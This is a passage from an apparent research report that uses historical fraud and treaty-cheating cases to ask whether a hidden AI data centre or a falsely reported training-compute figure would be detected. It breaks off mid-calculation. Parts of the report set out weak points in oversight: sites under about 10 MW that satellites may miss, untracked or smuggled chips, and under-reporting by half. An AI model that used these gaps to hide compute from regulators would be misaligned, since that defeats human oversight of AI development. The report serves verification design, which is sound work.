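Prosecutors also charged individuals. In 2015 an English jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, of conspiring to manipulate LIBOR, and in 2019 another jury convicted Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, of doing the same with Euribor. In *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court quashed both men's convictions.

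Hayes admitted asking submitters for figures that suited his trades, but said he wanted them to choose from a range of rates at which the bank could borrow. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission was not genuine if commercial advantage had played any part in it. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong. A submission was an opinion, so it was false only if the submitter did not believe it, and the jury should have decided whether the submitter believed it.

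The court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. It did not find that he was innocent or that nobody had manipulated LIBOR. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecuted the case, will not seek a retrial, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025). Its investigation led to nine convictions, and five of the others may also be unsafe (Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025)).

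The Supreme Court's ruling makes it harder to convict someone whose estimate stays within a plausible range. That is a problem for any rule that asks for an estimate based on vague inputs, as the rules on training compute do. But the Barclays submitters in the table would probably have failed even the Court's test, because they said they believed a different number from the one they submitted.

### Replacing opinions with transactions

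The first reforms tried to repair LIBOR. A British government review led to a new administrator. It also led to fewer rates, because more than half of the dollar loan lengths had little or no trading behind them. The administrator began publishing individual banks' submissions after a three-month delay, which made it less embarrassing to report a high borrowing cost but harder for outsiders to spot manipulation by traders. Youle estimated that using the median submission instead of the trimmed average would have removed almost all the distortion from trading motives, but the rate would still have been based on banks' opinions.

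Regulators eventually chose to phase LIBOR out. Its main replacement in dollar contracts is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the New York Fed has published since 2018. The New York Fed calculates SOFR from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt, typically worth well over $1 trillion a day, so a bank can't change the rate just by submitting a different number. It ranks these loans by interest rate and takes the rate at the midpoint of the total dollar volume.

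SOFR differs from LIBOR in that it is based on loans with collateral, so it does not reliably rise when lenders lose confidence in banks. In a crisis, a bank's borrowing costs may therefore rise faster than the interest it earns on SOFR-linked loans. Because SOFR covers only overnight loans, a three-month rate has to be derived from compounded daily rates or futures prices. SOFR can also be volatile, as on 17 September 2019, when a shortage of cash pushed it from 2.43% to 5.25% in a day.

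Traders can still try to manipulate a transaction-based rate by making real trades at unusual prices. In October 2006 a Barclays submitter who wanted a higher Euribor told a trader that the bank would "pay for some cash that morning" to help. Manipulating SOFR this way would probably require very large trades, and each would leave a record with a counterparty.

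## Which detection channels work, how fast, and what do they miss?

Insiders and newspapers raised doubts about LIBOR in 2007 and 2008, but only the banks' own emails proved the manipulation. In most of the other cases, too, one kind of evidence raised suspicion and another settled the question, often years later. Some of the dates below are judgement calls.

| Case | Start | First outside suspicion | Confirmation (lag) | What raised suspicion | What proved it |
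|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | 1948 | Early 1950s | 1993 (45 years) | Physical trace: ships hunting out of season | Insiders |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, when the treaty took effect | 1980 in public, earlier in private | 1992 (17 years) | Accident | Insiders |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1982 | May 1991 | July 1991 (9 years) | Physical trace | Physical trace |
| Southern bluefin tuna | 1985 | About 1991 | 2006, in part (21 years) | Unclear | Independent measurement: market sales |
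| North Korean plutonium | May 1992 | July 1992 | None for the amount | Physical trace | – |
| WorldCom's relabelled costs | April 2001 | None before the internal audit | June 2002 (14 months) | Audit | Audit |
| LIBOR at Barclays | 2005 | November 2007 | June 2012 (7 years) | Insiders | Audit: emails and recorded calls |
| Volkswagen | 2006 | 2013–14 | September 2015 (9 years) | Independent measurement | Independent measurement |
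| CFC-11 | About 2012 | By 2016 | 2018–19 (about 6 years) | Physical trace | Insiders, then official inspections |
| Wirecard | By 2015 | April 2015 | June 2020 (at least 5 years) | Statistical anomaly: odd figures in public accounts | Audit |
| Luckin Coffee | April 2019 | January 2020 | April 2020 (1 year) | Independent measurement | Audit |

Suspicion and proof came from different channels in six of the nine cases where both are clear. The exceptions are Iraq, Volkswagen and WorldCom. The count depends a little on which channel gets the credit. For example, an Iraqi engineer helped inspectors understand what they had photographed, and crediting him would raise the count to seven.

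This is probably because raising a suspicion takes much less access than proving it. A rival whaler could see a Soviet ship hunting out of season, and anyone could read Wirecard's accounts. Proof nearly always required an insider, or someone with the authority to search a site, open the records or demand an answer. Even Volkswagen, where outside measurements supplied most of the evidence, confessed only under pressure from regulators.

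In five of the ten confirmed cases (whaling, biological weapons, tuna, LIBOR and Wirecard), most of the known lag before confirmation came after somebody had voiced a suspicion. More clues would probably not have helped much in those cases, because nobody with enough authority was willing or able to follow up the existing ones. In the other five, outsiders noticed nothing for most of the lag, and confirmation came within about three years once they did.

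The table can't show which channel works best because it has only eleven cases, all of them well-documented scandals. To learn how often each channel works, researchers have to collect cases systematically.

### Who reveals fraud at large American companies?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to cover every reported fraud at a large American company between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, because law firms sue almost automatically when bad news lowers a company's share price. They then excluded several kinds of suit, including those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 cases at companies with more than $750 million in assets. All were alleged frauds, since companies almost always settle such suits without admitting wrongdoing.

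Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who first brought it to light. They credit the exposure of Enron, for instance, to a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press usually calls the whistleblower. In 64 cases the company's board or managers revealed the problem. The other 152 divide as follows. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

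| Who revealed it | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

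Employees revealed the most cases, but only by a small margin. Auditors and the SEC, the two groups with an explicit duty to look for false accounts, together revealed about one in six. Dyck and colleagues think differences in how easily each group can get information explain much of this. An employee or an industry regulator often learns about a fraud through ordinary work, while a securities regulator has to search for it among thousands of companies.

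The figure for short sellers is partly inferred. News reports credited them with only five cases, and the economists reassigned 17 more to them because bets against the company had risen unusually sharply in the three months before the news broke. Some of those investors may have been trading on doubts someone else had raised. The figure for employees may be too low, because a journalist or analyst who seems to have found a fraud alone may have had a secret tip.

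The ranking also depends on the law at the time. Auditors revealed 6% of the cases that ended before July 2002, when Congress tightened the rules on auditing after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and 24% of those that ended later. The later figure is only 9 cases out of 38, but an increase is plausible because auditors previously had little to gain by speaking up. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors when somebody else exposed it.

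### Do rewards bring more employees forward?

In the United States, someone who reports a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. Healthcare companies bill the government heavily, so their employees have a better chance of receiving this reward than most employees. Employees revealed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied (41%), but only 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%). The difference remained after they controlled for how heavily governments regulated each industry and how many layers of management its companies had.

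This is decent evidence that money matters, though it rests on seven people. The three rewards in the sample that had already been paid were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waits of five to ten years.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that rewards encourage false accusations. By their test, 13 of 30 lawsuits against healthcare companies were frivolous, compared with 272 of 471 in other industries. But these were shareholder lawsuits, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many worthless tips employees send to government agencies.

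### Why ordinary fraud comes to light sooner

Most fraud inside organisations ends much sooner than the cases in the first table. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, all investigated by ACFE members. The median fraud lasted 12 months, and a third lasted six months or less. Only 5% lasted more than five years, compared with eight of the ten confirmed cases in the first table.

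Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. A little over half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers.

But 90% of these cases involved an employee stealing or misusing the organisation's property, which managers generally want to know about because the organisation is the victim. Whistleblowers who did not use a hotline or other formal route most often told their direct supervisor. That makes sense when a clerk is stealing cash, but it did not help the engineers who objected at Volkswagen.

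False financial statements are a closer match for a falsified regulated quantity. They made up only 6% of the survey's cases and lasted a median of 24 months. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with 8 for those by ordinary employees. Detection probably takes longer when the people in charge are doing the hiding, and longer still when the whole organisation benefits.

In the same survey, frauds exposed by surveillance or automated monitoring had lasted six or seven months, those exposed by tips 12 months, and those exposed by external auditors 18 months. ACFE suggests that active methods can find fraud up to four times faster than waiting for someone such as the police to report it. Some of the difference is probably due to the type of fraud. Software that flags duplicate payments will catch a crude scheme early but may never catch a subtle one, which is then left for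 the auditors or the police.

### Who comes forward, and what happens to them?

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 whistleblowers to help governments design a reporting office for AI. They chose them at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by an American advocacy group and the other on Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Where a fact was missing for some people, they give a range. The low end assumes that none of the unknown cases fit, and the high end assumes that all of them do.

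| | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Had taken part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |

Beri and Baker say that sampling from famous cases biases some of these figures. Anonymity is the clearest example, because named whistleblowers make better news stories and are more likely to end up on a list. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, which did not depend on the whistleblower's fame, 10 of the 27 employees concealed their names. The low share with a financial motive may also be misleading, since only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

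Retaliation looks common in both samples. Of the employees in the corporate fraud study whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. People who expected worse treatment may have kept quiet, so a typical employee's risk could be higher than either figure.

The moral motive is harder to interpret. Beri and Baker checked several accounts of each case rather than take whistleblowers at their word, and a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers found a similar motive. But a sample of people who spoke up can't show what made them do it, because colleagues who knew just as much and stayed silent may have had the same moral views. At most a third of the 30 whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing, which fits the idea that complicity keeps people quiet, as it probably did at Volkswagen. This would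 be stronger evidence if we knew what share of everyone who knew about the wrongdoing had taken part.

Half of the whistleblowers first complained inside their organisation, while at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. A list of notable whistleblowers leaves out employees whose companies fixed the problem after the first complaint, so these figures can't show whether internal complaints usually fail.

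Tips also work only if someone acts on them. The SEC offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their tips lead to. In its 2024 financial year, it received about 25,000 tips and paid 47 people. Beri and Baker cite critics who say the SEC has only 30 to 50 staff to sort through the tips. Wirecard's auditors and regulators might have caught the fraud years earlier if German examiners had given more weight to a letter a whistleblower sent them in 2016.

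### How often are governments right about secret nuclear programmes?

There is much less systematic evidence about states. Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, compared how well American, British and German intelligence agencies tracked other countries' nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He wrote on Good Authority, a political science site, that American and British estimates were right "well over 90 percent of the time", while half of those from continental European agencies were wrong.

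Reviews that examine American nuclear intelligence case by case tend to call the record mixed. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb was most likely to come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. American agencies also did not foresee India's 1974 test, missed the calutrons Iraq built in the 1980s to enrich uranium, and overestimated Iraq's weapons programs in 2003. Their successes included penetrating the smuggling network that supplied Libya.

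Both descriptions can be true because they are based on different sets of judgements. Suppose analysts make 1,000 judgements about whether a country is secretly working on a bomb, and in 50 of those cases it is. If they get the other 950 right but miss half of the 50, they are right 97.5% of the time overall and 50% of the time when there is a bomb programme to find. A historian who studies only countries that built or tried to build bombs would see the 50% rate.

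Bollfrass's complaint about the case studies is fair, since official inquiries and journalists expose intelligence failures and have little reason to examine routine competence. But his article does not explain how he scored the estimates or how many of them were easy, so his 90% figure is not much use for judging a treaty. A treaty's members need to know how often a cheating country would be caught, and that could be well below 90%.

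His finding about the direction of the errors is more informative. Since the 1960s, agencies have underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it. We would expect this if most of the mistakes concerned real programmes that governments were hiding. The overestimate of Iraq's progress in 2003 was unusual.

Bollfrass also found that estimates tended to be better where the IAEA's inspection rules were stricter, even though inspectors mostly check declared sites. Estimates were worse for large programmes and for those that relied heavily on imports, although foreign suppliers ought to make a programme easier to trace.

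### How much fraud does nobody find?

All of these samples except Bollfrass's include only concealments that somebody exposed. They omit frauds that are still running, which makes estimates of how long concealment lasts too short, and frauds that a manager quietly stopped after a month, which makes the estimates too long. They also omit any kind of concealment that no channel can find, so they understate what detection misses.

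Arthur Andersen's collapse gave economists a rare chance to estimate how much corporate fraud normally goes undetected. Andersen audited roughly a fifth of America's large listed companies, including Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had a strong reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists, investors and short sellers were also looking for similar fraud at those companies.

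Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared these companies with those that had used other auditors. They counted only frauds that had started before December 2001, when nobody could have expected the extra scrutiny, and that came to light by the end of 2003. The reasoning is simple:

rate found at ordinary companies = rate of fraud × share normally detected

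rate found at former Andersen clients = rate of fraud × share detected under extra scrutiny

If the true rate of fraud was the same in both groups, it cancels out when we divide the first line by the second:

ratio of the rates found = share normally detected ÷ share detected under extra scrutiny

If the extra scrutiny found all the fraud, the denominator is 1, and the ratio is the share of fraud that is normally detected.

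The economists did this with four definitions of misconduct. The counts for each group below follow from their published totals and ratios.

| Measure | Found at 353 former Andersen clients | Found at 2,404 other companies | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrections to accounts, apart from clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
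| All securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Their best estimate combines the first two measures, because new auditors were most likely to find the problems those measures cover. It puts the share of corporate frauds that are detected at 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), so about two out of three go undetected.

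To estimate how common fraud is, they divided the amount that came to light by the share detected. In an average year between 1998 and early 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a substantial settlement:

3.4% ÷ 0.33 ≈ 10%

The confidence interval runs from 7% to 14%. The estimate depends partly on which detection rate is used. The 3.4% counts all securities fraud lawsuits, and dividing it by the detection rate for that measure, 0.47, gives about 7%. The same method applied to corrected accounts implies that 41% of large companies misreported something in a typical year, but many of those errors were probably minor.

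### Is two-thirds a lower bound?

Dyck and colleagues call their estimate of undetected fraud a lower bound because the extra scrutiny surely missed some fraud. If it found only 80% of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the share normally detected would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26, and nearly three-quarters would go undetected. The Enron scandal also made auditors and regulators more careful with other companies, which would have raised the rate of fraud found there. The method therefore again overstates how much fraud is normally detected.

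The argument depends on the first assumption, that Andersen's clients had not been committing more fraud than other firms to begin with. This may be hard to believe, since Andersen audited Enron, WorldCom and Waste Management. If its clients did commit more fraud, that would partly explain the extra frauds found among them, and the share going undetected elsewhere could be smaller than two-thirds.

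The economists tested this assumption on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, including Beneish's score, and found no statistically significant sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Corrections to accounts were slightly more common among them (16.4% of companies, compared with 13.7%), but the difference could easily be chance. If it were real, the share detected on that measure would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40.

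They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention should have faded. If Andersen's former clients were more prone to fraud, more fraud should still have come to light among them. For corrections and SEC releases, the two groups looked almost the same. For lawsuits the ratio was 0.63, which is not clearly different from 1 with so few cases, but leaves open the possibility that the former clients were more prone to fraud.

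The assumption seems reasonable, and the conclusion that a large share of fraud goes undetected is fairly convincing. The exact fraction is much less certain. The lowest figure, 0.29, is based on seven frauds at Andersen's former clients, and it would have been 0.41 if there had been five.

Other methods give broadly similar rates of fraud. In one survey that Dyck and colleagues cite, answers from finance chiefs at 169 public companies implied that about 18% of firms managed their earnings to misrepresent performance. A model based on Beneish's score also gave 18%. Estimates of the share detected vary far more. One model gives 6%, but it includes any manipulation of the accounts and implies that 73% of chief executives manipulate them.

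The one-third figure does not apply directly to fish catches or plutonium, because large American companies have outside auditors, and journalists, short sellers and law firms can all gain by exposing their fraud. Detection seems to get worse as those incentives weaken. An estimated 29% of securities fraud was detected at smaller listed companies, compared with 47% at large ones, probably because lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company.

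Nobody has a comparable estimate for states. The closest parallel to Andersen's collapse is Iraq, which outsiders searched far more thoroughly than usual after the 1991 war and the 2003 invasion. But two searches of one country are too few to calculate a detection rate.

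## Would a hidden AI data centre be found?

Iraq enriched uranium in buildings it had not declared, and nuclear inspectors who checked the declared ones missed the programme. A government or company could similarly report its known data centres accurately and train a model at an undeclared site. Outsiders would probably notice such a site if it drew 100 megawatts (MW) or more, but they could easily miss one drawing just under 10 MW, which could still reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

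### What a computing site leaves behind

Chips are probably the hardest part of an AI data centre to buy without leaving a record. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Iraq's calutrons, by contrast, needed only parts that any research laboratory could buy. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build secretly today.

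The next trace is the building. A large site needs a big power supply, and because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, it also needs a lot of cooling equipment, which is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group catalogues AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse in a satellite image: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

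| | AI computing | Plutonium | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest input to obtain | Advanced chips | Used reactor fuel | None; the raw materials are common |
| What escapes during the work | Heat | Tiny particles | Some of the gas itself |
| Where outsiders can detect it | At the site | Mostly at or near the site | Worldwide |
| What remains afterwards | Chips, buildings and records | Isotopes that date the work | Gas that lasts for decades |

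The last row shows the biggest disadvantage for AI inspectors. Americium in a glove box showed when North Korean technicians had purified plutonium, but no swab of a server will show what it calculated last year. An inspector who arrived after a training run would have to rely on records and witnesses. The operator controls its own logs, but the electricity company and the chip supplier also keep records.

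The witnesses would come from a fairly small group. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if several dozen took unexplained new jobs. But Scher also expects AI systems to do a growing share of the research, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

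### How much AI computing can outsiders locate?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to an owner. The 15% figure is out of date, as it comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million "H100-equivalents" delivered by then. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip can count as two or more. The 20.2 million is probably in the same unit, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

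The catalogue has since grown quickly. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI now lists 99 sites.

That percentage does not measure how likely outsiders are to find a hidden site. Epoch AI starts from company announcements, news reports and permits, which a secret project would avoid producing. Its researchers have found some sites by chance, such as Amazon and Microsoft data centres they noticed while looking for one of Meta's, but those companies were not running secret programmes. On the other hand, the catalogue prioritises large sites opened since 2024, and an intelligence agency could search much harder.

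Coverage is weakest in China. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites were there, although customs and production data suggest that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the country (Epoch AI's *AI chips*).

Researchers know more about who owns the chips than about where they are. But nobody tracked the 15.7 million chips from factory to owner, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers ownership from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. For example, Nvidia has said about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, and Epoch AI divides that half among them.

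Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more detective work, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This seems too confident, because a company whose total holdings are well known could still keep some of its chips at an undeclared site. The ownership figures for China also leave out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI cites newspaper investigations from 2024 that found widespread smuggling.

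Ordinary delays make the accounts even less precise. Epoch AI's reference estimate is that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. The other 4 million would mostly be in transit or awaiting installation. This gap is 400 times the size of a 10,000-chip cluster, so comparing worldwide sales with known use could not reveal a hidden cluster of that size.

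### How small a site can satellites find?

Once analysts know where a site is, they can estimate its size quite well. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling fans, estimates the cooling capacity from them, and works out how much computing equipment that could support. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But when the researchers mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got an implausible 1.5 GW.

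Images can also show when a site starts running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023 to 170 MW of computing equipment in August 2026. The researchers judged that the first building was working by June 2025, partly because some of its fans had left coloured streaks in the image. (A satellite camera may record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade shows up in several places.)

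Finding an unknown site is harder, and much harder when the site is small. The table below uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of cooling equipment. Like the example training run near the start of this report, it assumes a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
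| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers, unusual on a small building | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. The evidence for this limit is thin because it comes from a single image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Recognising a data centre in a chosen image is also much easier than finding one in a whole country.

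The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious, describing ordinary satellite photographs as poorly suited to finding even very large data centres from scratch because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI adds that Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, though one building can hold tens of thousands of chips. The 10 MW figure is therefore best treated as a rough guide. Intelligence agencies may do better than it suggests, and a search that uses only commercial photographs may do worse.

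A limit in megawatts also allows more computing as chips improve. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Horinger site uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, uses about 0.84. A 10 MW site would hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency and about 11,800 at Colossus 2's.

Heat sensors could help show whether a building is in use. SynMax's blog post *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW building that was due to start up in October 2025. The cooling units were in place, but the roof was uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running. In March 2026, a British firm launched a satellite that can take thermal images at 3.5-metre resolution, which might allow similar checks without flying a drone over the site.

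### What the xAI and Huawei cases proved

The best-known case of outsiders using aerial photographs to catch an AI company involved generators rather than chips. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Photographs from a commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

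The photographs showed that the site had far more turbines than its permits allowed, but not what the chips were computing. The case is good evidence that outsiders can check a declared site against its paperwork. Because the data centre's location was already widely known, it is weak evidence about whether they could find an undeclared one.

In October 2024, according to press reports at the time, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor and found a chip made by TSMC, although American export rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. Like an isotope measurement, a teardown can identify where something came from without relying on paperwork.

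But one processor could not show how many such chips Huawei had or where they were. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), a digest of work by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside the processors. That estimate relies on private supply-chain data, so it is hard to check. If it is roughly right, Huawei obtained millions of restricted parts even though very few companies make them.

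### Could several layers of checks find a hidden site?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are cautiously optimistic. They propose six largely independent layers of checks, any of which could in principle verify compliance alone:

1. security features inside the chips that log what they do
2. network taps that intercept the data passing between chips
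3. sensors that measure things like power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence gathering

Satellite images would only supplement these. Baker and colleagues say that states could probably get around the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. Inspectors also have to be able to reach the chips to attach taps and sensors, so the last three layers are likely to matter most for finding a hidden site.

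The layers help more if they fail independently. Suppose each of the last three has a 40% chance of exposing a site. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If the same thing defeats all three, such as a loyal and closely watched workforce, the chance stays near 40%. The Soviet biological weapons programme had that kind of workforce, and no senior insider defected until 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force.

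Koopmanschap and Barten agree that inspectors could control chips they know about, but doubt that inspectors could find the rest, partly because the paper considers smaller sites. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten ask what happens as better algorithms reduce the computing needed. The draft agreements they review set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the lowest limit in 29 days.

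Violations of rules on research would be harder to detect. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But researchers often need much larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at scale, and those would be easier to notice.

Whether a hidden data centre would be found also depends heavily on when governments start tracking chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because several smaller sites may be able to train a model together. If tracking worked, inspectors would have to search only for chips sold before it began. The computing power sold each quarter has grown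 about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, after two years of tracking, tracked chips would make up about 84% of all the computing power ever sold. The older chips would still matter if the computing needed for a violation kept falling.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) argues from a database of 33 arms control treaties that past inspection systems will be insufficient for AI. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, the technology changes faster than inspection rules, and the people best qualified to inspect can earn several times as much in industry. These difficulties are serious, but they mostly affect judging and policing known activity rather than finding a hidden data centre. The paper's proposed alternative, continuous monitoring of power grids and chip exports backed by on-site inspections, has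 much in common with the layered approach.

The more distinctive proposal from Andersson Sundén and colleagues is that unusual readings should trigger inspections automatically, so that nobody has to accuse a powerful state. The chemical weapons treaty lets any member demand an inspection at short notice, but none ever has. Automatic triggers might have helped with Soviet whaling, where many people had suspicions but nobody would act on them. But they would also raise false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW, which draw steady power around the clock much as an AI data centre does.

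## Would a false figure for AI training compute be found?

A developer can conceal training compute without a hidden data centre by training a model at a known site and reporting too low a number. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly shown that any developer misreported training compute to a regulator. The nearest allegation concerns a different duty. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised.

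This absence of cases is weak evidence that the figures are honest, because regulators have only just begun to look. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Even WorldCom's relabelling, one of the quickest frauds to come to light, lasted 14 months.

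Outsiders would probably notice if a developer reported a tenth of its true training compute, but they would probably miss it if the developer reported half, unless an employee spoke up or an auditor could inspect the company's records.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

AI companies generally keep their training compute secret from competitors, but on 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed an unusual amount about his company's. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them with much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The models below that figure included some that had advanced the frontier of what AI can do. He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute.

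A ceiling for "most" models does not give a figure for any particular model. The Commission should already have a figure for each model above the EU threshold, but the public does not. There is no particular reason to doubt McCandlish, because Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the regulatory threshold to 10^25, which would bring more of its own models under the rules.

Other disclosures are harder to use as a check on compute. OpenAI and then Anthropic published charts of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). More compute lowers loss, but so do better algorithms, and McCandlish credits algorithms with much of the recent progress.

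In September Anthropic also published estimates of how it divides its compute. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. But Anthropic did not disclose the total, so outsiders cannot compare the percentage with a chip count or an electricity bill.

### How accurate are outside estimates?

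Outsiders estimate training compute from the hardware or from the size of the model and its data. Either way, they usually have to guess some inputs. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%, and borrows a figure from similar models when a developer does not report one. In another analysis, it assumes 15–35% for pretraining, which barely overlaps with the first range, and only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scored attempts at tasks.

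Spending gives an equally rough answer. In early 2025 Anthropic told an outside writer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note reproduced by Willison (2025). Suppose that means $20–50 million, at Epoch AI's assumed price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip:

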